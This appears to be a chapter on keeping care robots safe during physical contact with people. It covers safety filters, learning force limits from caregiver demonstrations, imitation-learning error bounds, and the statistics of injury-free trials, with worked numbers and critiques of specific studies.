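The ultrasound robot's training had no rule against pressing too hard. A safety filter can add one. This separate layer checks each action the policy proposes and changes any that would break a limit. The dressing filter described earlier relied on a learned prediction of force. The filters below rely on the mechanics of the arm instead, so their designers can prove that, under certain assumptions, a limit holds for any policy.

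### Taking a screw from someone's palm

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm at the University of Glasgow that picks up small objects, such as screws, from a person's open hand, which it can hardly do without touching the palm. The researchers trained the policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, using a flat 0.5 kg plate in place of the hand.

The reward has four parts. The robot loses points for its distance from the hand and gains 500 when it makes contact. Two further parts encourage smooth movement and smaller steps close to the person. The fourth depends on the contact force $F_N$ and a limit $F_\tau$ of 50 N:

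$$r_s=\begin{cases}F_\tau\left(1-\dfrac{F_N}{F_\tau}\right) & F_N\le F_\tau\\[2ex]-F_\tau\,\dfrac{F_N-F_\tau}{F_\tau} & F_N>F_\tau\end{cases}$$

Both lines simplify to $50-F_N$, so each extra newton reduces the reward by the same amount below the limit as above it. The final version counts this term twice. Touching the palm at 10 N therefore earns 500 + 80 = 580 points, and hitting it at 60 N still earns 480, so the reward favors gentle contact but doesn't rule out hard contact.

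A policy trained only to reach the hand exceeded 50 N in 52% of simulated runs. Adding the force term reduced this to 13%, and using all four parts reduced it to 0.2%, with a median peak force below 10 N. The robot completed the task in 87.7% of runs according to the abstract, or 87.17% according to the results table. The paper also reports a single violation in 1,000 runs, which would be 0.1%, not 0.2%. A rival method trained with the force limit as a constraint had equally few violations but completed the task in only 55.6% of runs.

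Even if only 0.2% of touches exceed the limit, a robot that touches someone 40 times each morning will exceed it about once every twelve days, which is a lot for care. When Mulkana and colleagues added randomness to the simulated actions to imitate real conditions, they found that the policy alone could not guarantee safety, so they put a filter between the policy and the arm.

### How fast a margin may shrink

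The filter is a control barrier function. The designer chooses a margin $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit, then requires that

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\gamma h$$

The margin may shrink, but never faster than $\gamma$ times its current size. As it gets smaller it has to shrink more slowly, so it never falls below zero. At every instant, the filter looks for the action $u$ that satisfies this condition and is closest to the policy's proposal:

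$$\min_u\;\lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\gamma h$$

If the proposal already satisfies the condition, it passes through unchanged.

Singletary, Kolathaya and Ames (2020), in *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems*, added kinetic energy to barrier functions that keep a robot arm away from obstacles. Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, made the energy itself the quantity to limit. For an arm that moves in a straight line with effective mass $m$, speed $v$ and acceleration $a$, their margin is

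$$h=E_{\max}-\frac{1}{2}mv^2$$

Its rate of change is $-mva$, so the condition becomes a cap on acceleration:

$$a\le\frac{\gamma h}{mv}$$

If the effective mass is 4 kg, the energy limit is 0.5 J and $\gamma$ is 10 per second, the robot reaches the limit at 0.5 m/s. At 0.4 m/s it has 0.32 J of kinetic energy and a margin of 0.18 J, so its acceleration may not exceed 10 × 0.18 / (4 × 0.4), or about 1.1 m/s². If the policy outputs 3 m/s², the filter reduces it to 1.1 m/s².

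| Speed (m/s) | Kinetic energy (J) | Margin (J) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 5.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 1.13 |
| 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.22 | −0.92 |

In the last row, something has pushed the robot past its limit, and the filter makes it brake. Califano and colleagues prove that corrections from this kind of filter can only take energy out of the arm, whatever the controller, so the filter can't start a push itself.

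### A limit on energy is not a limit on force

The Glasgow filter limits kinetic energy to 0.30 J, which gives a top speed of 0.80 m/s for an assumed moving mass of 0.93 kg. When the policy commands a higher speed, the filter slows the movement without changing its direction.

Mulkana and colleagues write that this keeps the force below 50 N, because contact force depends on how quickly momentum changes. That in turn depends on the stiffness of the tissue, which their filter doesn't include. If a pinned body part is as stiff as the forearm in the earlier collision example, at 40,000 N/m, an impact with 0.30 J produces

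$$F=\sqrt{2kE}=\sqrt{2\times40{,}000\times0.30}\approx155\ \text{N}$$

Keeping the force on that tissue to 50 N would require a limit of 0.031 J, about a tenth of the paper's. At the paper's limit, a free hand weighing 0.5 kg would recoil but still experience about 92 N by the same model. A palm may be softer than a forearm, so these figures only illustrate the problem. The filter's mass of 0.93 kg may also be too low. The algorithm describes it as the mass of the "end effector", the gripper at the end of the arm. If that excludes the moving arm behind it, an impact carries more energy than the filter calculates.

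For washing, slow pressing is the bigger gap. In the earlier spring example, a sponge with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m pressed on a raised forearm with 100 N. Nothing was moving, so the kinetic energy was zero, the margin was at its maximum, and an energy filter would permit the push indefinitely. The filter would act only if the forearm slipped out from under the sponge and the 2.5 J stored in the controller's spring flung the tool forward. Califano and colleagues included a sudden loss of contact in their tests on a real arm and report that the filter worked robustly.

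Zanella and colleagues describe an alternative that does count slow pushing, called an energy tank. It is a software budget that the controller draws on whenever it puts energy into the arm. Its size is hard to choose. Rubbing against 2 N of friction along a 30 cm stroke uses 0.6 J, so a 0.5 J tank without refilling would run out before the first stroke ended. A tank large enough for a whole bath could release a dangerous amount of energy at once. Some researchers therefore also limit power, the rate at which the robot delivers energy.

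A designer can also apply the barrier condition directly to contact force, with $h=F_{\max}-F$. This approach fits a care robot's needs most closely, but it is less developed. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) argues that earlier barrier functions were designed to avoid collisions or limit energy, and that none directly incorporated safety measures for continuous, deliberate contact with a person, as in rehabilitation.

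### Twelve people and 360 handovers

The Glasgow researchers tested the policy and filter together on twelve healthy people. Each person held five objects in two hand positions, three times each, for 360 trials in total. A sensor at the robot's wrist measured the force into the palm 250 times a second.

Every peak force was below 10 N, 95% were below 7 N and most were below 3 N. The cylinder and the screw produced the highest forces, and the cube the lowest. Forces also differed between people, which the researchers attributed to how they held their hands and how much force they found comfortable. Judging by its degrees of freedom, their statistical test of the objects and positions seems to cover only eight of the twelve participants, and they don't explain why.

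These are good results for the whole system, but they don't show that the filter works. The policy exceeded 50 N in at most 0.2% of simulated runs without any filter, so 360 trials at that rate would contain fewer than one violation on average. The researchers did not run the real robot without the filter or report how often the filter changed an action. The gentleness probably came mainly from the policy and the participants, who had instructions to act cautiously.

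During the handovers, some participants also helped the robot by moving slightly so that it could grasp the object, which a person who can't move their hand couldn't do. In 30 separate reaching trials, the robot's average error was 1.7 cm, 2.7 cm and 4.2 cm along the three axes, and only half the reaches ended within 1 cm of the goal. Mulkana and colleagues attribute part of the error to the filter suppressing small corrections near the target, and they suggest that the approach could extend to dressing and bathing. A 4 cm error would matter more in those tasks, because the robot could wipe across a person's eye instead of their cheek.

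### A humanoid that learned to hug without a filter

Shibata, Amaya and colleagues (2026) relied on training alone in *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction*. Their humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned from motion-capture recordings of pairs of people to hug, shake hands, high-five, link arms and pat someone on the back.

Training had two stages. A "teacher" policy first practised in simulation with full knowledge of its partner's position. One part of its reward scored the force $F$ at each place where the two bodies should touch:

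$$r_{\text{force}}=\begin{cases}e^{-0.5(5-F)} & F<5\ \text{N}\\ 1 & 5\le F\le50\ \text{N}\\ e^{-0.05(F-50)} & F>50\ \text{N}\end{cases}$$

A hug at 20 N scores 1, while one at 100 N scores $e^{-2.5}$, or 0.08, the same as not touching at all. The teacher also loses points for pressing above 5 N where the bodies shouldn't touch. But the whole force term has a weight of only 0.5, while the reward for reaching the right spot has a weight of 5 and is available in full at any force above 1 N. The band also suits hugs better than washing, since the therapists who bathed a manikin used 2 N or less.

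In the second stage, a "student" policy learned to imitate the teacher using only depth images and measurements of the robot's posture and movement. The student never received the force reward. Shibata and colleagues expect it to be gentle because it copies a gentle teacher, and they describe no check on its force once it runs on the robot.

The real robot succeeded in 31 of 50 trials:

| Interaction | Successes in ten trials |
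|---|---|
| Hug | 8 |
| Pat on the back | 8 |
| Handshake | 5 |
| High-five | 5 |
| Linking arms | 5 |

For the handshake and high-five, the robot succeeded if its hand came within about 15 cm of the partner's, so a trial could count as a success without any touch. For the other three interactions, the partner stood still while the robot approached and completed the movement. The researchers report no contact forces from these trials. The force reward may have made the robot gentler, but the 31 successes are not evidence of that. The researchers leave to future work how the robot can safely break off contact when the partner pulls away, although in a hug that is probably when a person most needs the robot to let go.

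### What the guarantee assumes

A filter offers more protection than a reward because its limit doesn't depend on what the policy learned. However, Pagliarani and colleagues warn that active safety systems can fail when the robot loses sight of what it needs to observe, mispredicts human movement, uses a wrong model, gets feedback too late or has no feasible action left.

The contact model and delay are easiest to see in a filter that limits force directly. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, force rises at a rate of $kv$, and the barrier condition limits the speed of pressing:

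$$v\le\frac{\gamma\,(F_{\max}-F)}{k}$$

Suppose the limit is 20 N, the sponge is pressing with 10 N, $\gamma$ is 10 per second and the designer has measured a stiffness of 2,000 N/m. The filter then lets the robot press inwards at up to 5 cm/s. If the sponge slips and its hard holder touches the forearm, the contact stiffness rises to 40,000 N/m. At 5 cm/s, the force now climbs by 2,000 N every second and passes the limit after 5 milliseconds. If the force reading arrives 10 milliseconds late, the force has already reached 30 N. The proof is correct for the soft sponge but does not cover contact with the holder.

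Sensing the person matters even with an energy filter, which needs no contact model. The filter counts only the robot's speed, but Zanella and colleagues point out that the harm in a collision depends on the relative speed of the two bodies. If the robot moves at its permitted 0.5 m/s and a spasm throws the person's arm towards it at the same speed, the collision has four times the energy the designer planned for. As with the speed limits described earlier, the robot also has to recognise which body part it might hit.

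People also push on the robot. Califano and colleagues calculate what happens when the filter has no measurement of such a push. If the push supplies power $P$ and the energy settles at a steady value, it ends up above the limit by

$$E-E_{\max}=\frac{P}{\gamma}$$

A push of 7 N on an arm moving at 0.7 m/s supplies about 5 W. With a $\gamma$ of 10, the 4 kg arm from the earlier example would settle at 1.0 J, twice its limit, while a $\gamma$ of 100 would reduce the excess to only 0.05 J. However, a high $\gamma$ lets the robot run almost to the limit before the filter acts, so it has to brake more sharply. Measuring the push accurately solves the problem, but that requires another sensor or estimate that can fail.

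Finally, the filter fails when no available action keeps every contact force within its limit. For example, the robot's forearm may lie between a person's ribs and upper arm, with both contacts at their force limits. Moving away from either one presses harder on the other. If holding still also leaves the force too high because the person is breathing in, no action satisfies both conditions and the calculation has no solution.

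Weak motors can cause the same problem, since the filter may require more braking than they can supply. In *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions*, Lawan, Han and colleagues (2026) treat motor limits as soft constraints, which the calculation may exceed at a penalty. Their method is designed to respect the limits whenever a feasible answer exists. When none exists, the software can still produce a command, but the motors can't supply torque beyond their limits. They tested the controller in simulation.

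### When stopping does harm

Most machines can stop as a fallback, which is usually right for an arm moving through empty space. But if a robot has trapped someone's wrist against a bed rail, stopping keeps the wrist trapped. An energy filter doesn't help, because a motionless robot has no kinetic energy. The robot needs to yield or back out the way it came.

If the robot is holding a person up, yielding is dangerous. A 1.4 kg forearm that falls 20 cm gains about 2.7 J, more than five times the 0.5 J limit in the example. A person rolled halfway onto their side could fall back or off the bed. The robot should instead hold its position and then lower the person slowly. This takes power and working motors, so cutting the power could do more harm than whatever triggered the stop.

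So no single fallback is always safe, and the robot has to detect whether it is moving freely, trapping someone or supporting them. This again depends on recognising contact, which is open to the kinds of error found in the feeding robot's classifier. Pagliarani and colleagues ask designers to specify how the robot recovers when the filter's assumptions fail. They propose measuring how long the robot takes to return to safety and how small the margin becomes during recovery, and reporting separately the trials in which it never recovers. Neither the handover study nor the humanoid study reports such measurements.

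### Fewer dangerous proposals

Since a filter can run out of safe actions, Pagliarani and colleagues argue that safety should shape the policy from early on. If the policy keeps proposing unsafe movements, the filter has to act at the edge of the limit, where it may interrupt abruptly, spoil the task or find no safe action. During a bath, the sponge could lurch towards the face and stop short on every stroke, and few people would stay relaxed even if the force never exceeded the limit.

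ContactRL supports this argument better than it supports the filter, because changes to the reward alone removed nearly all the violations in simulation and left the filter little to correct. *CBF-RL* (2025) uses a barrier function during training, both to filter the actions the policy tries and to reward safe behaviour, because a policy filtered only at run time may never learn the limit. A humanoid trained this way climbed stairs without a run-time filter. Omitting the filter saves computation but gives up the guarantee, so for a robot that touches frail people it seems wiser to train with the limit and keep the filter too.

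Pagliarani and colleagues also want the robot to allow for uncertainty before it acts. For each possible action, it should predict a lower bound on the safety margin, set so that the real margin falls below it in no more than a chosen share of test trials. Suppose the force limit is 20 N and the share is 5%. If the robot predicts that a fast stroke will stay below 22 N in 95% of cases, the bound is 1 − 22/20 = −0.1, and the robot rejects the stroke. A slower stroke that it predicts will stay below 15 N in 95% of cases has a bound of 0.25, so the robot may perform it. If no action has a positive bound, the robot uses its fallback.

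The share of strokes that turn out worse than predicted has to be much smaller than 5% for a task with many repetitions, since at 5% a bath of 40 strokes could include two such strokes. Designers also have to check the predictions against real trials, including trials with poor visibility and conditions outside the training data. A record of every filter intervention would help them see which situations the policy handles badly, and could also supply examples for monitors that learn to recognise failures.

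## What safe demonstrations cannot teach about danger

A safety filter enforces a force limit that people have already chosen. Ideally, a robot would learn the limit from caregivers and then learn to respect it. But caregivers' recordings contain almost no dangerous contact, which causes three problems. First, very different limits fit the same recordings. Second, a robot that copies the recordings can drift into situations they don't cover. Third, trials without injuries are weak evidence that injuries are rare.

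### A limit of 9 N or 90 N

Suppose a clinician washes a patient's arm in pressure-sensing gloves, and every force she applies lies between 2 and 8 N. If the patient comes to no harm, the highest safe force $L$ is at least 8 N. The recordings don't narrow it down any further. A clinician who presses just hard enough to remove the soap would press the same way whether the limit was 9 N or 90 N:

$$P(\text{forces}\mid L=9)=P(\text{forces}\mid L=90)$$

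Ten thousand more strokes between 2 and 8 N would leave the two probabilities equal.

The recordings would be informative about the limit if her choice of force depended on it. If she picked each force at random between zero and the limit, a stroke would stay below 8 N 89% of the time with a limit of 9 N, but only 9% of the time with a limit of 90 N. Twenty strokes that all stayed below 8 N would then be $10^{20}$ times as likely under the lower limit. Caregivers don't choose forces at random, so to infer a limit from safe behaviour, a learner needs to know why the caregiver behaved as she did.

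If a designer set the force limit at 8 N, the highest force recorded, the robot could hardly turn anyone over, since the occupational therapists sometimes needed more than 20 to 30 N for that. Even 8 N may be too much for a patient with thinner skin than the one in the recordings.

### When a detour reveals a limit

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) shows when safe behaviour does reveal a limit. Suppose a clinician moves a sponge between two points 40 cm apart on a patient's back, along a curved path 46 cm long. If she always takes the shortest safe path, her detour shows that every shorter path crosses something she was avoiding, perhaps a sore, even though she never touched it.

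The method needs to know what the demonstrator was trying to minimize, here the length of the path, and which movements were physically possible. Software generates many possible paths that are cheaper than the recorded one, then divides the space into cells and looks for a map of unsafe cells that fits all the paths. With $O(z)=1$ for an unsafe cell and 0 for a safe one, the map has to satisfy

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}}O(z)=0,\qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper path}}O(z)\ge1$$

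So the demonstration contains no unsafe cell, and each better-scoring path contains at least one. A better-scoring path that differs from the demonstration in many places is weak evidence, because any of those places could be unsafe. The software therefore also tries changing a single point. If the changed path scores better, the new point must be unsafe, since the clinician has shown that every other point is safe.

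Chou and colleagues illustrate this on a grid of 25 squares with a U-shaped unsafe area. Before any demonstration, there are about 33.6 million possible unsafe areas.

| Demonstrations | Possible areas, using only the squares visited | Possible areas, also using cheaper paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three possibilities differ only in two squares. Every shorter path that enters one also enters the other, so no demonstration of this kind can show which is unsafe. Straight paths reveal nothing about which squares are unsafe, because no shorter path exists to compare them with.

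Chou and colleagues also prove that the method can establish danger only in the outer layer of an unsafe area, no thicker than the distance covered in one time step. A path that goes deeper has to cross that layer first, and either part could be what makes the path unsafe. For force, a designer can infer the rest by assuming that 30 N is never safer than 20 N, but there is no such rule for a map of the body.

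The inference is weaker because people rarely take the best possible path. If the clinician's paths may be up to 10% longer than necessary, only paths shorter than 46/1.1 = 41.8 cm must be unsafe, which still includes the straight 40 cm path. If they may be 20% longer, the cutoff falls to 38.3 cm. No path between the two points is that short, so we can't infer from her detour that any path is unsafe. When people steered a simulated car around an obstacle, the researchers treated paths at least 10% better than the demonstrated ones as certainly unsafe and gave the rest a lower probability. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments.

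### The same reasoning with force

Suppose the benefit of scrubbing with force $F$ is $r(F)=-(F-12)^2$, so that scrubbing works best at 12 N. A clinician who chooses the best force within the limit $L$ satisfies

$$\frac{dr}{dF}=\lambda,\qquad \lambda\,(F-L)=0,\qquad \lambda\ge0$$

$\lambda$ is the benefit she would gain per extra newton if the limit were slightly higher. If she scrubs with 12 N, the slope of $r$ is zero, so $\lambda$ is zero and the limit could be 12 N or anything higher. If she scrubs with 8 N, the slope is 8, so $\lambda$ is also 8, which is possible only if $L$ is exactly 8 N. But if scrubbing worked best at 8 N instead of 12 N, the same recording would be consistent with any limit of 8 N or more.

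Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, built a learning method on conditions of this kind. They train a model on safe demonstrations to predict what each action leads to. They then use the model to generate nearby behaviour that would earn more reward, and treat this behaviour as evidence of where the limit lies, so no robot has to carry it out. In simulation, they report better safety than earlier methods that learned from fixed recordings and needed data from possibly unsafe policies. For skin, the weak point is probably the predictive model, because it is trained only on safe contact and so has the least basis for its predictions just beyond the limit.

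In care, the larger obstacle is knowing what the caregiver wanted. Her path may curve because of a sore, because she is protecting her own back, or from habit. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) reduces this problem by estimating the demonstrator's aims along with the constraint, but the designer must be able to write down a family of aims that includes them. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), which turns language instructions into robot control, still relies on the original reasoning that if a simulated movement would serve the demonstrator's aims better than the demonstrated one, it must break some constraint.

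Researchers can also ask for more informative demonstrations. A demonstration is informative only where it reaches the limit. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes software that estimates the limit and how uncertain that estimate is, then picks start and end points that should force the next demonstration to touch the limit where the uncertainty is greatest. In simulation and on a real robot arm, this located the limits more accurately than random start and end points did. The method works well for an obstacle that the demonstrator can see, but for a patient's skin it would mean repeatedly asking a clinician to press as hard as the skin can bear.

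All these methods recover the limit that the demonstrator acted on, so they can't reveal a danger she was unaware of. The places a caregiver avoids touching could be a good guide to visible wounds and spots the patient has complained about. They can't supply the missing injury threshold for fragile skin, because caregivers don't know it either. Zhang and colleagues' survey of safe learning accordingly describes robots that must respect force limits specified by people.

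### How small errors accumulate

Even a robot with the right limit can get into trouble by drifting away from the demonstrations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had published earlier. Suppose a cloned policy $\pi$ chooses a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the demonstrator encountered. Over a task of $T$ steps, in which each step costs between 0 and 1, its expected total cost $J(\pi)$ satisfies

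$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's own cost. The square appears because a wrong action can take the robot somewhere unfamiliar, where every remaining action may also be wrong. With 80 steps, the maximum length of a trial in the 2025 dressing study, and an error rate of 0.1%, isolated errors would add an expected 0.08 mistakes. The bound allows 6.4.

This is a worst case, and most robots do better. A simpler calculation gives the chance that the robot leaves familiar situations at all. If the chance is 0.1% at each step, then over 80 steps it is

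$$1-0.999^{80}\approx0.077$$

or 7.7%. At two dressings a day, that happens about once a week. A ten-minute wash at ten steps a second has 6,000 steps, which raises the chance to 99.8%. Leaving familiar situations doesn't mean hurting someone, since the policy may still choose a reasonable action and a soft spring reduces the force of a bad one.

More demonstrations don't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a video game, on a track floating in space, by copying a person's steering. It fell off about as often no matter how many laps it copied, because the person's laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In a second game, the trained character often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so it never showed how to get free. Similarly, a skilled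 caregiver who always guides the sleeve clear of the elbow never shows a robot how to free a sleeve that has caught.

### Labelling the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). A policy first learns from ordinary demonstrations. Then it performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken there. The researchers add these labels to the original data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat. Early on, the expert may also take control part of the time, so that a poor policy doesn't spend the whole run in useless situations.

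In the kart game, each cycle added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After five cycles the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it didn't fall at all.

DAgger also improves the bound. Suppose the policy errs at a rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, and one mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u=3$ and the earlier numbers, this is 0.24 instead of 6.4. The improvement depends on mistakes being easy to correct. A sponge that has wandered 1 cm off its path can move back, but even a perfect expert can't undo a tear in the skin, so $u$ is large and the bound is no longer reassuring.

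The kart learned to stay on the track from repeated falls, and the game put it back in the middle after each one. A care robot learning this way would have to catch sleeves on people and rub them too hard, because the expert labels a situation only after the person is in it. This is unacceptable when the situation may injure them.

Healthy volunteers can reasonably let a soft, force-limited robot make milder mistakes, such as missing part of an arm or pulling a sleeve at a poor angle, as they did in the dressing studies. A clinician could later label the recordings with how she would have responded, although she would have to judge this from images and force readings without having felt the contact. DAgger could use these labels to teach a robot to recover from small errors before they become large ones, but the data would still not include the dangerous situations.

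### What 168 trials without an injury can prove

Suppose a robot injures someone with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of $n$ trials without an injury is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 95% upper bound on the rate is $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05.

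The new policy in the 2025 dressing study had 168 trials. Even if nobody was injured in any of them, the injury rate could still be as high as 3/168, or 1.8% per dressing. At that rate, a person whom the robot dresses twice a day would be injured about 13 times a year. The true rate is probably far lower, but the trials alone can't show that.

| Trials without an injury | 95% upper bound per dressing | Injuries a year at two dressings a day |
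|---|---|---|
| 168 | 1.8% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.7 |
| 21,900 | 0.014% | 0.1 |

To show that a person would suffer at most one injury in ten years, researchers would need 21,900 dressings without an injury. That is 30 years of dressing one person, or about 110 days of dressing a hundred people. If one injury occurred, the requirement would rise to about 34,600 dressings.

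Even these figures are optimistic, because the 168 trials involved only 12 people. If injury depends mainly on the person, for instance on how easily their skin tears, repeated trials with the same person add little information. With twelve independent observations, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 22%, so the robot could injure more than a fifth of people. This bound applies only to people like those in the study, who were all under 40. The count of trials would also have to start again after a major change to the policy.

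A run-time force cap can rule out some injuries on mechanical grounds, to the extent that its assumptions hold. A designer then needs trials only for the risks the cap doesn't cover, such as rubbing, trapped limbs and failures of the cap itself.

### Adding failures to the data

Because safe recordings have these gaps, researchers have tried adding unsafe ones. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, where a small robot has to drive through a cluttered room to a goal using a laser scanner and no map. They ran an existing policy in simulation and saved 200,000 samples, nine from successful runs for every one from a run that ended in a collision.

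A collision shows the robot what to avoid but not what to do instead, so the researchers used collisions and successes differently. They trained with implicit Q-learning, as in the 2025 dressing study, but estimated how good each action is from both kinds of data and had the policy copy only the successes. They limited collisions to 1.5% of the samples in each update of the estimates to keep the robot from becoming too timid.

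They compared four versions in three simulated rooms:

| Training | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, successes only | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Offline reinforcement learning, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Offline reinforcement learning, all data mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Offline reinforcement learning, collisions used only to judge actions | 85.3% | 10.9% |

Comparing the second and fourth rows gives the fairest measure of what the collisions contributed, a reduction of 1.4 percentage points in the collision rate. The standard deviations range from 1.6 to 3.7 points, so this difference could be due to chance. The paper describes 50 tasks per room in each of three trials, but some of its percentages can't come from 150 tasks, so the versions may not have had equal numbers of trials. The researchers also ran the policy on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one,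 where it avoided collisions that the other versions had, but they don't report how many runs they made.

In the third row, which is more relevant to care, mixing in the failures gave the worst result, probably because the robot partly copied the movements that led to collisions. A recording of a robot pulling harder on a caught sleeve could cause the same problem if a policy learned from it as if it were another demonstration.

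Some failures are also more useful than others. Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, recorded 50 successful and 50 failed attempts by people steering a simulated robot arm to lift a cube. They started with a standard imitation method, whose Transformer network gives different weights to different parts of its input. For each recording, they added a short list of adjustable numbers that shifts those weights. Training makes the weights for successes differ more from those for failures. In a new attempt, the robot uses the numbers from the successful recording whose first camera image is most similar to its current view.

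The standard method succeeded 71.0% of the time when trained on successes alone and 71.6% when trained on both successes and failures. The new method, trained on both, succeeded 77.8% of the time. The researchers then ranked the failures by how much their weights differed from those of the successes, and retrained the new method with only ten failures at a time. The success rate was 79.4% with the ten failures closest to the successes, 78.6% with ten from the middle, and 71.8% with the ten furthest away. With ten random failures, it averaged 75.8%.

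The standard deviations between training runs were 2 to 5 points, so the closest and middle groups are indistinguishable, though the gap to the furthest group is more convincing. The researchers suggest that a failure which nearly succeeded shows which small detail mattered, while one that was completely different mostly reflects other circumstances. If this also holds for care, a few recordings of sleeves that almost caught could be more useful than many recordings of dressing attempts that went wrong from the start. But the experiment measured whether the robot lifted a cube, and "close to success" described the network's internal weights, which have no known relation to danger.

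### A monitor trained on simulated failures

Researchers can also use failures to train a separate monitor for the policy. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) does this for a robot arm that picks up objects. The monitor scores each moment on whether the object is in view, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is in a good position to grasp. A network combines the three scores into a number $h$, which is negative when the task is about to fail.

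A good score now doesn't guarantee a good score later, so the monitor estimates the lowest score on the way to the end of the task:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\min\big(h(s_t,a_t),\;\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is the action and $\gamma$ is a discount for later steps. If the scores for the next four steps are 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5 and there is no discount, $Q$ is already −0.2 at the first step. When $Q$ is negative, the software makes up to ten small adjustments to the proposed action, stopping once $Q$ is no longer negative.

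The monitor must be trained on failed attempts to recognize failure. Ahmed and Begum made a visual copy of the workspace from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. In this copy, they moved objects by up to 5 cm, turned them by up to 30 degrees and added noise to the robot's movements. They ran about 500 attempts per task without breaking anything, and about 40% of the attempts failed.

They then tested the real robot on picking one sweet out of a group and putting an object in a bowl, with the objects moved in the same way. The policy succeeded in 20 to 25% of attempts without the monitor and in all 50 attempts at each task with it. This is a large effect, although the reported 25.0% would mean 12.5 successes in 50 attempts. By the rule of three, 50 successes out of 50 are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%.

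On held-out recordings, the monitor classified 0.84% of unsafe moments as safe and 1.58% of safe moments as unsafe. It gave an average of 0.41 seconds' warning. A sponge moving at 5 cm/s travels about 2 cm in that time, so the warning could help during a slow wash but not during a sudden spasm.

A robot that stops when it is unsure, as is commonly proposed, may still miss danger. Ahmed and Begum trained five copies of the policy and used disagreement between them as a warning sign, but this was barely better than guessing because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action. Another monitor, trained to label moments as safe or unsafe, recognised danger well, but its corrections led back to safety only 6.9% of the time. Recognising a dangerous contact is therefore a separate skill from getting out of it, and a care robot would need both.

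Ahmed and Begum acknowledge that the monitor is less reliable near contact. Their visual copy doesn't simulate contact forces, and it predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. The monitor also doesn't score how hard the robot presses. The designers could add such a score, but they would need simulated examples of excessive force on skin and a limit that defines "excessive".

The three experiments involved walls, a cube and small rigid objects, so they did not test whether any of these methods works for contact with skin. Hitting a wall is usually an obvious failure, but washing a person can look successful while injuring the skin, and the bruise may appear only the next day. Researchers would have to label such failures before a robot could learn from them.

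### Substitutes for real danger

Researchers can trap a manikin's wrist against a bed rail or pull its caught sleeve as hard as they like, and sensors on its body can record the forces, but the results may not transfer to people. The 2023 dressing robot reached the upper-arm marker in all 50 of its manikin trials, so by the rule of three its failure rate should have been below 6%, but with people it was 43%. Manikin tests can therefore provide good evidence of a problem but only weak evidence of safety.

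Simulation can produce any number of failures. It is probably most useful for studying geometry, such as which routes trap a limb between the robot's arm and the person's ribs. It is least useful for predicting the forces of that contact, as the dressing research found.

Near misses come from real bodies. They include a sudden rise in force that ended before the emergency stop, an intervention by the safety filter, or a moment when the person flinched. The cube experiment suggests that such cases are worth collecting, but counting them does little to tighten the bound on injuries. Suppose 20 of the 168 dressings, or about 12%, contained a near miss and none caused an injury. By the exact formula, up to 14% of near misses could injure someone. Multiplying the two percentages gives 1.7% per dressing, hardly better than the earlier bound of 1.8%. Near misses are useful mainly because they show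 how things start to go wrong, including in ways nobody had predicted. However, a robot without a shear sensor won't record a near miss that consists of rubbing.

Deliberate stress tests give much stronger evidence about a known danger than ordinary trials do. If a sleeve catches in one dressing out of 20, it would catch about 15 times in 300 ordinary dressings. If none of those dressings caused an injury, the upper bound on the injury rate would be 1% per dressing, or 7.3 injuries a year. If researchers instead make the sleeve catch 300 times and no force exceeds a level known to be safe, the upper bound is 1% per catch. That is 0.05% per dressing, or about one injury from a caught sleeve every three years. This bound is 20 times as tight, but it applies only to caught sleeves and depends on the estimate of one in 20 being right.

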